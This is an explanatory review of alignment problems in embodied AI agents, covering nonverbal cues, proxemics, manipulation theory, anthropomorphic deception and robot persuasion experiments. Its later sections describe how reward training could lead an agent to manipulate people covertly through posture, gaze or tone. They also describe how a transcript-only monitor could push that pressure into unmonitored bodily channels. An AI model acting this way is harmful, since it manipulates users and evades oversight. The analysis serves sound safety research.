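# Alignment problems of AI agents with bodies, in virtual reality and in robots

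## What it means for an AI agent to act through a body

An AI system is aligned when it does what its users and overseers would endorse, and misaligned when it does something they would reject if they saw and understood it. The familiar examples come from chatbots, which affect people only through written words. Some AI systems also control a body, which affects people through where it stands, where its eyes point and how its voice sounds, as well as through the words it speaks.

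An embodied agent is an AI system that controls a body, either a robot or an animated figure in a virtual space. A virtual agent is the animated kind, such as a shop assistant in virtual reality (VR) or a tutor with a face on a laptop screen. A human-controlled avatar can look exactly the same, but a person moves it, usually with a headset and hand controllers. People often call both "avatars", but the distinction matters because people can react differently depending on whether they believe they are dealing with a person or an AI.

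A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture and similar means. Examples in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction* (Urakami and Seaborn, 2022) include Pepper, a human-sized humanoid, and Cozmo, a small toy-like robot with facial expressions. In some experiments, a hidden operator chooses the robot's words or movements while the participant believes that the robot acts alone. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, and some of the older evidence comes from such experiments.

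### Channels other than words

A nonverbal channel is any way of affecting a person other than words. Urakami and Seaborn, who apply categories from communication studies to robotics, define a nonverbal cue as anything to which a person assigns meaning, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition also suits safety work, because it avoids the question of what a robot intends and includes accidents such as motor noise or a flat voice. It also implies that a body is never neutral. Even a robot that stands still with its back to a visitor communicates something. This kind of communication is harder to inspect than a sentence because it has no clear beginning or end.

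People often open an exchange with a look, as when a diner catches a waiter's eye. In one experiment that Urakami and Seaborn cite, a robot kept eye contact with a single member of a group, and people took it to favour that member. In another, a gaze cue sped up the handover of a bottle of water. The designers of a virtual agent called Linda had it look at users either 90% of the time, to make it seem extraverted, or 30%, to make it seem introverted, but they detected no effect.

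Facial expression includes the smile a shop assistant keeps up through a complaint because the job demands it. A machine can use this channel with a very simple face. One team gave a food-waste recycling bin simple light-up eyes and wordless sounds to convey pleasure and dismay. Gesture includes pointing to the exit or giving a thumbs-up for "great". Posture includes leaning in or slumping while listening. Urakami and Seaborn suggest that a robot teacher could stand upright with its legs slightly apart to create authority, and that a service robot could bend a little toward the customer to convey respect. These are design ideas, not findings, but both openly use posture to influence people.

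People communicate through distance, as when a stranger takes the seat next to the only other passenger on a bus. They also communicate through touch, and a hand on the shoulder is comforting from a friend but unwelcome from almost anyone else. Tone, called prosody in the technical literature, is the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech, and it can make the word "fine" mean either agreement or its opposite. Silence can come across as rejection when someone expects a reply. Listeners often hear an emotionless synthetic voice as a lack of empathy, whatever the words are.

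People produce some of these signals on purpose and others without thinking. *Invisible Strings* (Lewis, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls pointing and deliberate looks explicit communication, and breathing, body language and the small hand beats that accompany speech implicit communication. It cites earlier findings that people respond more quickly to a robot whose gestures are faster, and that a robot's apparent breathing rate changes the emotion people see in it. The paper's own principles draw on puppetry texts and a focus group of three professional puppeteers, so they are craft knowledge, not measurements. One of them is that an audience will always assume a puppet has emotion, even when it is still.

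### Hall's distance zones

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall gave proxemics, the study of how people use and interpret distance between bodies, its name and its best-known measurements. According to Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the work began when he talked to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. They measured the distance whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four after watching people in social situations.

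| Zone | Distance between people | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.46 m | embracing, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.2 m | talking with friends or family |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | dealing with acquaintances |
| Public | 3.7 m and beyond | speeches and lectures |

The boundaries between zones depend on what people can sense at each distance. Inside the intimate zone, a person can feel the other's body heat, smell their hair and see their features blur. According to Hall, most of this sensing happens outside awareness, so people feel that someone is too close without being able to explain why.

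Engineers have relied on these figures more than Hall did. Hall compiled them from observations and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern seaboard of the United States. He called them "only a first approximation" and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. A robot also gives off no breath and little of the warmth that helps to mark Hall's innermost boundary. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) notes that many robot studies still use the zones, although the 0.45 m intimate limit differs when one party is a robot. Pedestrians also want more room and feel less comfortable when a robot moves faster. A programmed stopping distance of 0.46 m is therefore only a starting point for testing.

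### From microphone to movement

Suppose a visitor to a virtual showroom tells a virtual sales agent, "I'm not sure I need the extended warranty." In the conventional design, that sentence passes through a chain of separate programs.

The agent first receives data from sensors. A VR headset supplies sound from its microphone and the position of the visitor's head and hands, and some headsets also track the eyes. A robot would have cameras, and often depth and touch sensors. Speech recognition then converts the sound into text, which omits any hesitation in the visitor's voice unless a separate program labels it. The text goes to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model also receives the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps a line derived from the sensors, such as a note that the visitor is 1.5 m away and facing the door. It generates a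 text reply and, in many designs, a few stage directions, such as "smile", "point at the product" or "step closer".

Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound and sets its pitch and pace. The simplest way to move the body is to use a gesture library, a set of stored movements such as nods and shrugs, from which software picks according to the stage directions or to rules about the words. An animation system blends the chosen movements, matches the lips to the sound, steers the eyes and fills the gaps with blinks and shifts of weight. Other systems replace the library with a motor model, a learned model that generates movement from the speech or the text. On a robot, a controller then translates the result into motor commands. Speech and movement have to be synchronized, because a late nod can mean something else. Researchers on virtual agents wrote notations for this timing, such as the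 Behavior Markup Language, and Urakami and Seaborn propose that robot designers borrow them.

Safety checks usually examine text or prevent collisions. One filter can examine the recognised speech before it reaches the language model, and another can examine the reply before it is synthesised. A check that reads only the words exchanged is a transcript monitor. On a robot, a further layer close to the motors limits speed and force, and halts the machine when a laser scanner or similar sensor detects a person in its path. None of these checks is designed to judge whether the sales agent stepped closer and lowered its voice on the word "regret". With the conventional chain, an engineer can at least keep a readable record by logging the stage directions and the name of every stored gesture.

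Newer designs can remove that trail. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound, not necessarily with any readable text in between, so the same computation produces a reply's words and its tone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for a 2024 model of this type, describes how red teamers (people who probe a system for weaknesses) stress-tested the risks that audio input and output introduced. For disallowed content, however, the company applied its existing moderation to transcripts of what users and the model had said. It also used mainly transcripts to score text evaluations it had converted to audio, and assessed the sound itself only when testing a feature of the sound, as with voice generation. These transcripts recorded the model's behaviour but were not a step in producing it.

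Such models have since begun to generate the timing of their speech too. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduces two full-duplex voice models, which process incoming sound and respond continuously instead of waiting for a speaker to finish. The larger one launched in July 2026 as the default voice model for paying users. A plain transcript preserves little of such a model's interruptions and long pauses.

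A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, typically as a rapid stream of small position changes for an arm, a hand or a wheeled base. Some versions first write out a plan in words, but a plan such as "hand the patient the cup" doesn't specify how fast the arm approaches or how near the robot stops. A filter can still screen the instruction before the model acts on it, and a controller can still cap the force of the resulting movement. But the model sets the manner of the movement between those two checks, in numbers that nobody can read as they would read a sentence.

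### Why people respond socially to machines

Tone and distance matter partly because people respond socially to talking machines. *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, argues that people apply to computers and television the social rules they apply to each other, automatically and without believing that the machine is a person. The book calls this the "media equation", meaning that media equal real life. It proposes an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so the brain has no separate way of handling social signals from an object.

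The supporting experiments date mostly from the 1990s. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to computers with gender cues, and favoured a computer that belonged to their team, even when they denied that computers deserved such treatment. In further work that *Talking body* cites, people preferred computers that flattered them. These computers followed fixed rules and kept no memory of the user, and the typical experiment was a single session. Applying the results to a current agent that adapts to its user is therefore an extrapolation, and the effects could be stronger or weaker than in the experiments.

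The main doubt is whether the original effect still exists. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the best-known experiment from "computers are social actors" (CASA), the research programme that grew up around the media equation. In the experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In the 1994 original, with ten people in each condition, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were trying not to hurt the first computer's feelings. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them.

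This counts heavily against the strong version of the theory, which Reeves and Nass put as "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". It is weaker evidence about robots, because the experiment deliberately used a plain desktop computer that had no face or voice and did not call itself "I". Heyselaar also concedes that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data and so been polite to both. However, Leichtmann and Nitsch looked for the politeness effect with a robot in 2020, and their data did not support it, according to FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a register of replications. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a rival account, in which people with enough experience of machines develop separate social habits for them. On that view, people would still respond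 socially to a robot, but not by the rules they use for each other.

A related idea is social presence, which varies by degree. It is the feeling of being with a real social partner with whom one can exchange thoughts and emotions. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) pooled 146 studies that compared how people responded to an agent and to a human who performed equally well. Agents felt less present by 0.28 of a standard deviation across nine studies, a small difference. People also behaved less generously and helpfully toward agents (by 0.65) and rated them less competent (by 0.46).

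By contrast, trust did not differ significantly, and neither did what Zhou and colleagues call social alignment, which covers taking a partner's advice, moving in time with them and adjusting one's distance from them. Across 22 studies, the gap in social alignment was 0.004, with strong statistical support for no difference. Nonverbal influence would work through these responses, and they seem to persist even though people rate the agent as less of a social being. The literature search ended in February 2024, and the pool mixes robots and virtual humans with bodiless chatbots, including some that hidden operators controlled. The result describes how people react to machines in general and cannot show what any current system does with those reactions.

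### Three suspected failures

Covert persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works partly because the person does not notice it, as when an agent tips a decision by using a warmer tone for one option. A boundary violation occurs when an agent, without a person's consent, comes too close to them, touches them, stares at them or reads their body. An unmonitored channel is a means of influence that existing checks either do not record or cannot reliably judge.

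## Theories of how gaze, gesture, distance and tone can go wrong

### Persuasion, manipulation and what people notice

A shop assistant's smile influences customers and hardly anyone objects, so a theory of covert persuasion has to explain where acceptable influence ends. Philosophers usually begin by contrasting persuasion with manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate. Coercion leaves a person with only one reasonable option. Both are open, because the target usually knows they are being influenced. Manipulation, on their view, is hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. A lie can work this way, and so can a cafeteria's decision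 to put the salad at eye level, though they accept that a large enough benefit might justify manipulation of the second kind.

Applied to an embodied agent, the view gives a short argument:

1. An agent manipulates people if it exploits a weakness in how they decide and they could not easily notice.
2. People take in another body's distance, gaze and tone largely without attending to them.
3. An agent can use these signals to tip a decision.
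4. Therefore, an agent that tips a decision in this way manipulates, even if everything it says is true.

Hall's observation that people feel crowded without knowing why supports the second premise. The condition about exploiting a weakness is still necessary, because plenty of unnoticed influence is innocent. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may never notice what the nurse did, but nobody has manipulated them. The weakness condition is hard to apply to nonverbal behaviour, because a warm voice might exploit a customer's wish to be liked, or it might just be easier to listen to.

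Susser and colleagues' definition also requires intention, which a designer can have but a machine may lack. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal to ascribe intent to a system that "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour serves an objective. An agent that plans to lean in when it mentions the price would meet this test, but one that leans in out of trained habit might not. The term "covert persuasion" covers both agents, since it requires only that the influence works partly by going unnoticed.

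The main objection is that some manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts theories of manipulation into those based on trickery, pressure and bypassing reason. It points out that people can hardly fail to notice nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip. In one of Klenk's cases, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. A robot could do the same without words, by drooping and sighing whenever someone declines its offer.

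Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence. Klenk replies that influence would then stop being manipulation whenever its target noticed it, so whether a car salesman manipulates would depend on how alert the customer is. Regulators might also conclude that they should educate customers and leave the salesman alone. This reply counts against the claim that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware. It counts less against the weaker idea, which Susser and colleagues also express, that the attempt to hide is what matters.

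Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. This definition suits gesture well, because an agent that points to the exclusions in a warranty reveals a reason, while one that leans in reveals nothing about whether the warranty is worth its price. But the definition is broad. The Encyclopedia observes that dressing up for a job interview is also an attempt at non-rational influence, and few people would call it manipulation. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects that much of it is permissible, as when parents steer small children. An auditor can therefore use the definition to choose which behaviour to examine, but not to decide which behaviour to forbid.

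Experiments with text agents indicate that it still matters in practice whether influence is hidden. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. When the interface named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, people's beliefs moved 78% less toward that objective. The interface also explained the possible harm, so naming the tactics and incentives may not account for the whole reduction. The chatbot still had some influence, as expected if the objection about open manipulation is right.

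AI agents can persuade people covertly without a body. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical dilemmas with text agents. In the emotional dilemmas, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral agent. Yet about 86% described the manipulative agent as helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one. An agent with a body can also push people through gaze, gesture, distance and tone, without changing its words. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can settle whether such a push also takes away someone's autonomy.

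### Rosenberg's control loop

A second argument concerns speed and feedback. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, compares a persuasive virtual world to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and switches the heater to reduce the difference. In Rosenberg's version, the user replaces the house, and the headset replaces the thermometer, since it can track gaze, posture and facial expression and might later track heart rate. The target is a third party's agenda, such as an advertiser's or a government's. The controller is an AI agent that keeps changing what the user sees and hears until the user's behaviour comes closer to that agenda.

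In Rosenberg's example, a user in a virtual coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table, both of them virtual agents, chatting about their new car. The user believes this is a private conversation between strangers. The couple talk more about performance if the user's pupils widen at the mention of horsepower, and they drop the subject of self-driving if the user's blood pressure rises when they mention it.

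In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg argues from three premises: the agent can sense how a person reacts, it can change its behaviour in response, and repeated correction brings a system closer to its target. He concludes that real-time sensing combined with real-time influence is much more dangerous than either alone. Good salespeople already work this way, but Rosenberg answers that software can detect expressions too slight for a human to see, and can store what worked on each person for next time. As evidence that AI is persuasive, he cites a 2024 experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Those debates took place in text, so they support the claim about persuasive power but don't test the claim about sensing.

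The thermostat comparison is weakest in its third premise. A thermometer measures exactly what the thermostat controls, and turning on the heater reliably warms the house. But pupils also widen in dim light, and the same smile can attract one customer and annoy another. People can also resist being steered. When participants in Smith and colleagues' study learned of the tactics, their replies showed 16 strategies for responding to or resisting the chatbot. A noisy loop can still work if it runs over enough conversations to average out its mistakes. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some steering, but none to expect control as close as a thermostat's.

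A chatbot already runs a version of this loop when it reads an objection and answers it, but it relies mostly on what the user chooses to type. An embodied agent can also use reactions that people didn't mean to reveal, and it can respond with a glance or a pause as well as a sentence.

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the same process in terms of information. In its knowledge-based persuasion model, an agent's knowledge of itself, the user and the context shapes the content of its message and the delivery, which includes tone, gaze and gesture. The user then forms attitudes toward the message and the agent, and those attitudes determine whether the persuasion works. In Rosenberg's loop, sensor readings would supply the knowledge of the user.

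Vonschallen and colleagues tested a reduced version of the model with 113 people and a GPT-4 text agent that recommended ways to divide resources in fitness, nutrition and investment scenarios. People were more likely to follow the agent's recommendation when it had information about them or the topic. Giving it a personality had no significant effect, possibly because the study was small. If the model is right, designers could limit manipulation by limiting the information an agent has about a person, without having to recognise each manipulative gesture. But the same information also improves legitimate advice, and agents in the experiment that lacked information about the topic sometimes made things up.

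### Deception by design

A body can also mislead people about what kind of thing they are dealing with. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes four levels of anthropomorphic deception, based on what a system claims about itself. The paper defines agency as acting independently toward a goal, and selfhood as having a lasting identity with emotions, beliefs or desires.

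| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | There is no claim to justify |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | A humanoid that says it is just a robot | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, with no correction | A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
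| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | A companion that says it misses the user | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

Babel and colleagues want informed consent at every level of their scale, which also covers chatbots. They put the companion app Replika at Level 3, the top level, because it tells users that it loves and misses them. A humanoid robot starts at Level 1 before it has spoken, because its shape alone suggests human qualities.

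The scale is harder to apply to movement. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" jumps from Level 0 to Level 3, and Babel and colleagues suggest that a reminder that it is a robot would bring it back to Level 1. They also treat wordless movement that expresses a goal or an emotion as a claim to humanlikeness, but the corrections they describe are sentences. A robot's shoulders might sag at every refusal while it repeats that it is only a machine. A monitor that reads only the transcript would rate this robot as highly transparent, even though its shoulders still suggest disappointment. The scale needs a rule for when a robot's words and movements conflict.

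*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains how the philosopher John Danaher separates a robot's lies about the world from two kinds of deception about the robot itself. In superficial state deception, a robot appears to have a capacity it lacks, as when painted eyes suggest that it can see. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has, for example by turning its painted eyes away while a camera in the side of its head keeps recording. Danaher considers the hidden kind the most serious and calls it betrayal, because people let their guard down when they think nobody is watching.

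On this reasoning, an agent can violate a boundary by looking away while it keeps observing, because looking away signals that it has stopped. A text agent can also conceal what it collects, but it can't use gaze to do so. Berzuk and colleagues object that Danaher underrates superficial deception, which can make people trust a robot too much. For instance, a patient who believes that a bedside robot is watching over them may not call a nurse.

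Berzuk and colleagues argue that disclosure often cannot solve these problems. They apply the standard for informed consent in medicine and research, which requires that people understand what they agree to and decide freely. In their view, social robots trigger instinctive reactions even in people who know that the robot is a machine, so information doesn't remove the false impression or the pressure, and being informed is not enough for valid consent. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which nearly half the participants obeyed a robot that urged them to continue a dull task, although they knew they could stop.

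The argument depends mostly on the claim about instinct, which is open to doubt. Heyselaar could not reproduce the politeness effect on desktop computers, which suggests that at least some "automatic" reactions to machines fade. Smith and colleagues also found that information can protect people, at least in a text chat where the warning arrives with the manipulative message rather than in a form signed beforehand. The argument could also rule out too much, since people react instinctively to human salespeople and courts still uphold the contracts they sign.

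Berzuk and colleagues give a better answer by pointing to how a robot differs from a salesperson. A robot may see and remember far more than its face suggests, and it influences people who cannot influence it in return. They add that Canadian courts presume people can judge whom they are dealing with when they meet face to face, a presumption that a robot undermines. They base their remedy on the law on serving alcohol, which gives a bar duties to its customers because it profits from a risk they are poorly placed to judge. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys a robot would owe people some protection even after telling them everything.

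None of this shows that an expressive body is dishonest as such. Berzuk and colleagues mention restaurant robots that hesitate before taking a plate, which gives diners time to react. They also report the view that people should judge robots by outward behaviour, as they judge professionals. Patients want a nurse to be kind and attentive, and do not usually insist that the nurse feel affection for them. On this view, a signal is honest if the person can rely on it. A robot that turns its head toward the place its camera is filming tells people something true and useful, and so does a pause that really precedes a movement. A droop after a refusal usually corresponds to nothing that the customer needs to know. (Engineers can also design a robot's motion to hide its goal, which plainly fails the test.)

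The evidence of usefulness varies in quality. Berzuk and colleagues' own case study describes one autistic child who made more eye contact with a small humanoid robot than with a teacher, in a session of about 15 minutes. An honest signal can also put pressure on people. For example, an agent that leans in because it hears better up close is accurately showing that it is listening, but leaning in may also make a customer more likely to buy a warranty.

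### How a reward can select a posture

An agent can make harmful gestures that its designer never intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that the incentive to manipulate depends on a system's power to influence people. If a system can change people with little effort, and its reward depends on what they do, changing them will often increase that reward. Nonverbal behaviour such as leaning forward takes an agent almost no effort.

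In an invented example, a virtual sales agent asks visitors to accept an extended warranty, always in the same words. When its posture is neutral, 40% of visitors accept, and when it leans in, 46% do. If the agent is trained with a reward of one point per acceptance, leaning in earns it 600 more points over 10,000 requests, but a transcript of its words would not show the change in posture.

The mathematics is simple. Let *p* be the share of requests at which the agent leans in. Its expected acceptance rate is

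0.40(1 − *p*) + 0.46*p* = 0.40 + 0.06*p*

This rate keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so training that follows the reward ends with an agent that always leans in. Chance could hide the advantage in a small trial. With 100 requests in each posture, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 6-point difference. With 1,000 requests in each, it falls to about 2.2 points, making the advantage fairly easy to detect. A busy shop might collect that much data in weeks, even if nobody had asked whether posture matters.

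Sensing makes the result worse, and it can produce Rosenberg's loop without a third party planning it. Suppose that half the visitors look hesitant. They accept 20% of the time when the agent is neutral and 40% when it leans in. The confident half accept 60% of the time when the agent is neutral but only 52% when it leans in, because some find it pushy. The overall rates are still 40% and 46%. But an agent that can recognise hesitation will lean in only with the hesitant visitors and reach 50%, or 5,000 acceptances. All of its extra sales come from people who were unsure, and the confident visitors, who might have complained, are never pressured.

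Adding a penalty for discomfort could reverse the outcome. If leaning in makes an extra 5% of visitors uncomfortable and the penalty is *c* points per uncomfortable visitor, always leaning in raises the total reward only if 0.06 is greater than 0.05*c*, so *c* must be below 1.2. The penalty works only if someone measures the discomfort, and a reward based on sales alone gives nobody a reason to do so.

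The argument depends on training affecting how the body moves. If a fixed rule picks the gestures and the reward adjusts only the spoken words, training cannot change the posture. A language model that writes stage directions can learn to write "lean in" more often, and a model that generates movement directly can learn the movement itself. An operator can also arrive at the same posture without machine learning, by comparing sales under two animation styles and keeping the one that sells more.

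It also matters why the extra 600 people accepted. Some may have finally listened to a good offer because the agent seemed attentive, while others may have accepted to end the conversation. Counting acceptances doesn't distinguish the two groups. Tracking cancellations, or asking customers a week later whether they are still glad of the purchase, would help to tell them apart.

Text agents show a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can accidentally reward sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement, because people like it. Unlike a gesture or a tone of voice, a sycophantic sentence stays in the text, where a reviewer can find it.

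### Three kinds of unmonitored channel

A channel of influence can escape oversight in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

If the company keeps only transcripts, some of the sales agent's behaviour goes unrecorded, such as leaning or lowering its voice. Logging the agent's joint positions, audio output and distance from the visitor would solve this problem.

Other behaviour is recorded but not judged. A robot's owner may have months of video and motor logs but no test for whether a movement put pressure on anyone. Vonschallen and colleagues also left persuasive behaviour out of their statistical model because, they write, the field still lacks reliable ways to measure message content and delivery systematically. Their experiment used only text chat. Storing more video does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as undue pressure and find a way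 to detect it.

The remaining kind is behaviour that checks do not classify reliably. One reviewer may see attentiveness where another sees intimidation, and both could be right about different visitors. Even a fairly accurate detector can be of little use if the problem is rare. Suppose, as another invented example, that an agent applies undue pressure in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A detector that catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise 1,070 alarms, of which only 80 are correct. With more than nine in ten alarms false, reviewers may soon stop checking them.

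Asking the visitors is only a partial solution. Berzuk and colleagues describe a framework by Tromp and colleagues that rates a technology's influence by how strong it is and by whether people feel that their decision came from outside or from themselves. Visitors who feel they chose freely to buy would have no influence to report.

Gaps in monitoring can also change what an agent learns. If a pushy sentence would win the sales agent 48% acceptance, compared with 46% for leaning in, training without a filter favours the sentence. A transcript monitor that blocks the sentence makes leaning in the best remaining option, so the agent learns to apply pressure with its body instead of its words. This can happen without any intention to evade the monitor, because training still favours whichever remaining behaviour works best. The shift requires that nonverbal pressure works and that training can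 adjust the agent's nonverbal behaviour. Otherwise, the filter removes the pressure.

A company can keep every word a chatbot writes, but detecting manipulation in those words is still difficult. An agent with a body also behaves in ways that ordinary logs omit and for which nobody has agreed a standard. Auditing this behaviour raises a consent problem that text chat largely avoids, because an auditor can't judge whether an agent stood too close or stared too long without knowing where the visitor was and how the visitor reacted. Collecting that information means tracking the visitor's body, which violates a boundary unless the visitor has agreed to it.

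## Experiments on persuasion by robots, and on what a body adds

The invented sales agent learns to lean in only because leaning in wins extra sales. Researchers have run experiments with robots since about 2005 to measure whether a machine's posture, gaze or voice changes what people do. Most of the robots followed a script or had a hidden operator, so the results are evidence about how people react to a robot's behaviour, not about which behaviour a current AI system would choose.

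### Gesture, gaze and voice

In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) had 32 participants rank items by how useful each would be for surviving in a desert. A humanlike robot then suggested changes, using expressive bodily cues such as gaze and gesture, an expressive voice, both, or neither. Compliance meant changing the ranking as the robot suggested, so existing agreement with the robot did not count.

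People complied significantly more when the robot used nonverbal cues than when it used none, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. Each of the four conditions had only about eight people, so the size of the advantage of bodily cues is very uncertain. The task also makes people more likely to take advice, because few know whether a mirror is worth more than a coat in a desert. In other experiments, people followed a robot's advice more readily when a task was difficult.

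The body may have had more effect than the voice because it offered more cues. The robot used several bodily cues together, while the vocal condition changed only how it spoke. Movement may also do more than a voice to make a machine seem like a social partner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) pooled experiments on social cues published up to May 2020 and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Movement increased both social presence and trust more than voice did. For social presence, the effect was 0.24 to 0.30 for movement and 0.16 for voice. For trust, it was 0.20 to 0.31 for movement and 0.13 for voice.

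These are averages over a few very different studies, and at most four of them tested movement and social presence. All types of cue together had an effect of about 0.17 on presence, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation between people. Xu, Chen and You left out experiments that measured trust through behaviour, such as how people divided resources, so a robot that moves well may seem more trustworthy without people doing what it asks more often.

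Nakagawa and colleagues (2013) found that a robot could motivate people more by making the gesture of whispering to them. Lowering the robot's voice as well made no further difference. The gesture probably also brought the robot closer, so distance could explain part of the effect. Voices may matter more now than in these experiments, since a 2026 voice model can time its pauses and interruptions to suit the listener.

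Gaze seems to matter at least as much as gesture, but the two do not combine predictably. Ham and colleagues had a robot tell a story about the consequences of lying, and varied whether it gestured and whether it looked at its listeners. Gaze and gesture strengthened each other in their 2011 experiment, but they found no such interaction in a 2015 experiment with the same kind of storytelling robot. An auditor who tested a robot's gaze and gestures separately could therefore miss an effect that appears only when the robot uses both.

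### Authority, height and distance

Authority and height both tend to help people persuade others, but neither seems to help a robot in the same way. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) compared presenting a robot as a peer with presenting it as an authority figure, and found that people were more willing to follow the peer.

Text chats show a similar pattern. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people about topics such as whether social media make people stupid. Among 32 people in the standard text condition, beliefs moved less when the model's messages relied more on authority. This is only a correlation, because the model chose its own arguments and may have cited authorities more often to people who were already resisting. But it also appeared in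 750 debates from an earlier study.

People do still obey robots that are in charge, as nearly half did in the dull-task experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite. The finding about peers means only that a friendly robot may be more persuasive than a commanding one. This is not reassuring for anyone worried about covert persuasion, because people may not recognise friendliness as an attempt to influence them, as they easily can with a command.

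In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with no face or voice, a small service table on wheels. They stacked modules to make it either 95 cm or 132 cm tall. Forty-four students finished a short computer task and heard that the experiment was over. While each student waited for course credit, a hidden researcher used a game controller to steer the table into the room. It stopped 110 cm from the student and presented a tablet with a request to answer 300 questions voluntarily. Students could stop after every 25 questions, so the researchers could measure compliance by how many they answered, which was more precise than a yes or no.

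Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one, and reported less discomfort with the short one (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale). About the same number picked up the tablet in each group (17 and 15 of 22), so height seems to have affected how long people continued rather than whether they began. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 after adjusting for the students' own height and age. If the table's height made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

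In interviews afterwards, students said they wanted to help or were curious, and none attributed their compliance to the robot's characteristics. Their answers are compatible with influence they weren't aware of but don't prove it, because each student saw only one table and had no reason to think its height could have been different.

A robot that stands close to someone and looks at them can also put them off. In *Social Robot Persuasiveness based on Gaze and Proximity*, Mubin, Neupane and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a shop. Nao was either near or far, and either used gaze or did not. People liked the combination of closeness and gaze less. The video may understate this reaction, because viewers can't feel crowded by a robot on a screen as customers in a shop can. The study also measured how persuasive people thought the robot was, not what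 they bought.

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, 2009), a thesis, describes a six-week field experiment in which a humanoid robot asked visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston for donations. Siegel varied the robot's apparent gender, its distance from the visitor, whether it shook hands, and whether visitors could see the person operating it. Siegel reports that all of these factors strongly affected the interaction. Visitors responded better to a robot of the opposite sex, and women behaved differently when they had company.

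Donations are a more convincing measure than opinions about a robot, but here they were imprecise. Most visitors gave either nothing or $5, so an average donation of $2.50 could describe a group in which nobody gave that amount. The donations mainly showed whether people gave, which provides less information per person than a count of questions does. A later experiment on robot gender did not fully support the opposite-sex effect.

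### Which findings recur

By August 2019 researchers had published at least 60 experiments on persuasion by social robots. In the more consistent results, robots usually persuaded people better than pamphlets, phones or machines without social behaviour did. They also did better when they used more verbal and nonverbal cues, although gestures alone had only marginal effects. People's cultural background and whether companions were present also affected how well robots persuaded them.

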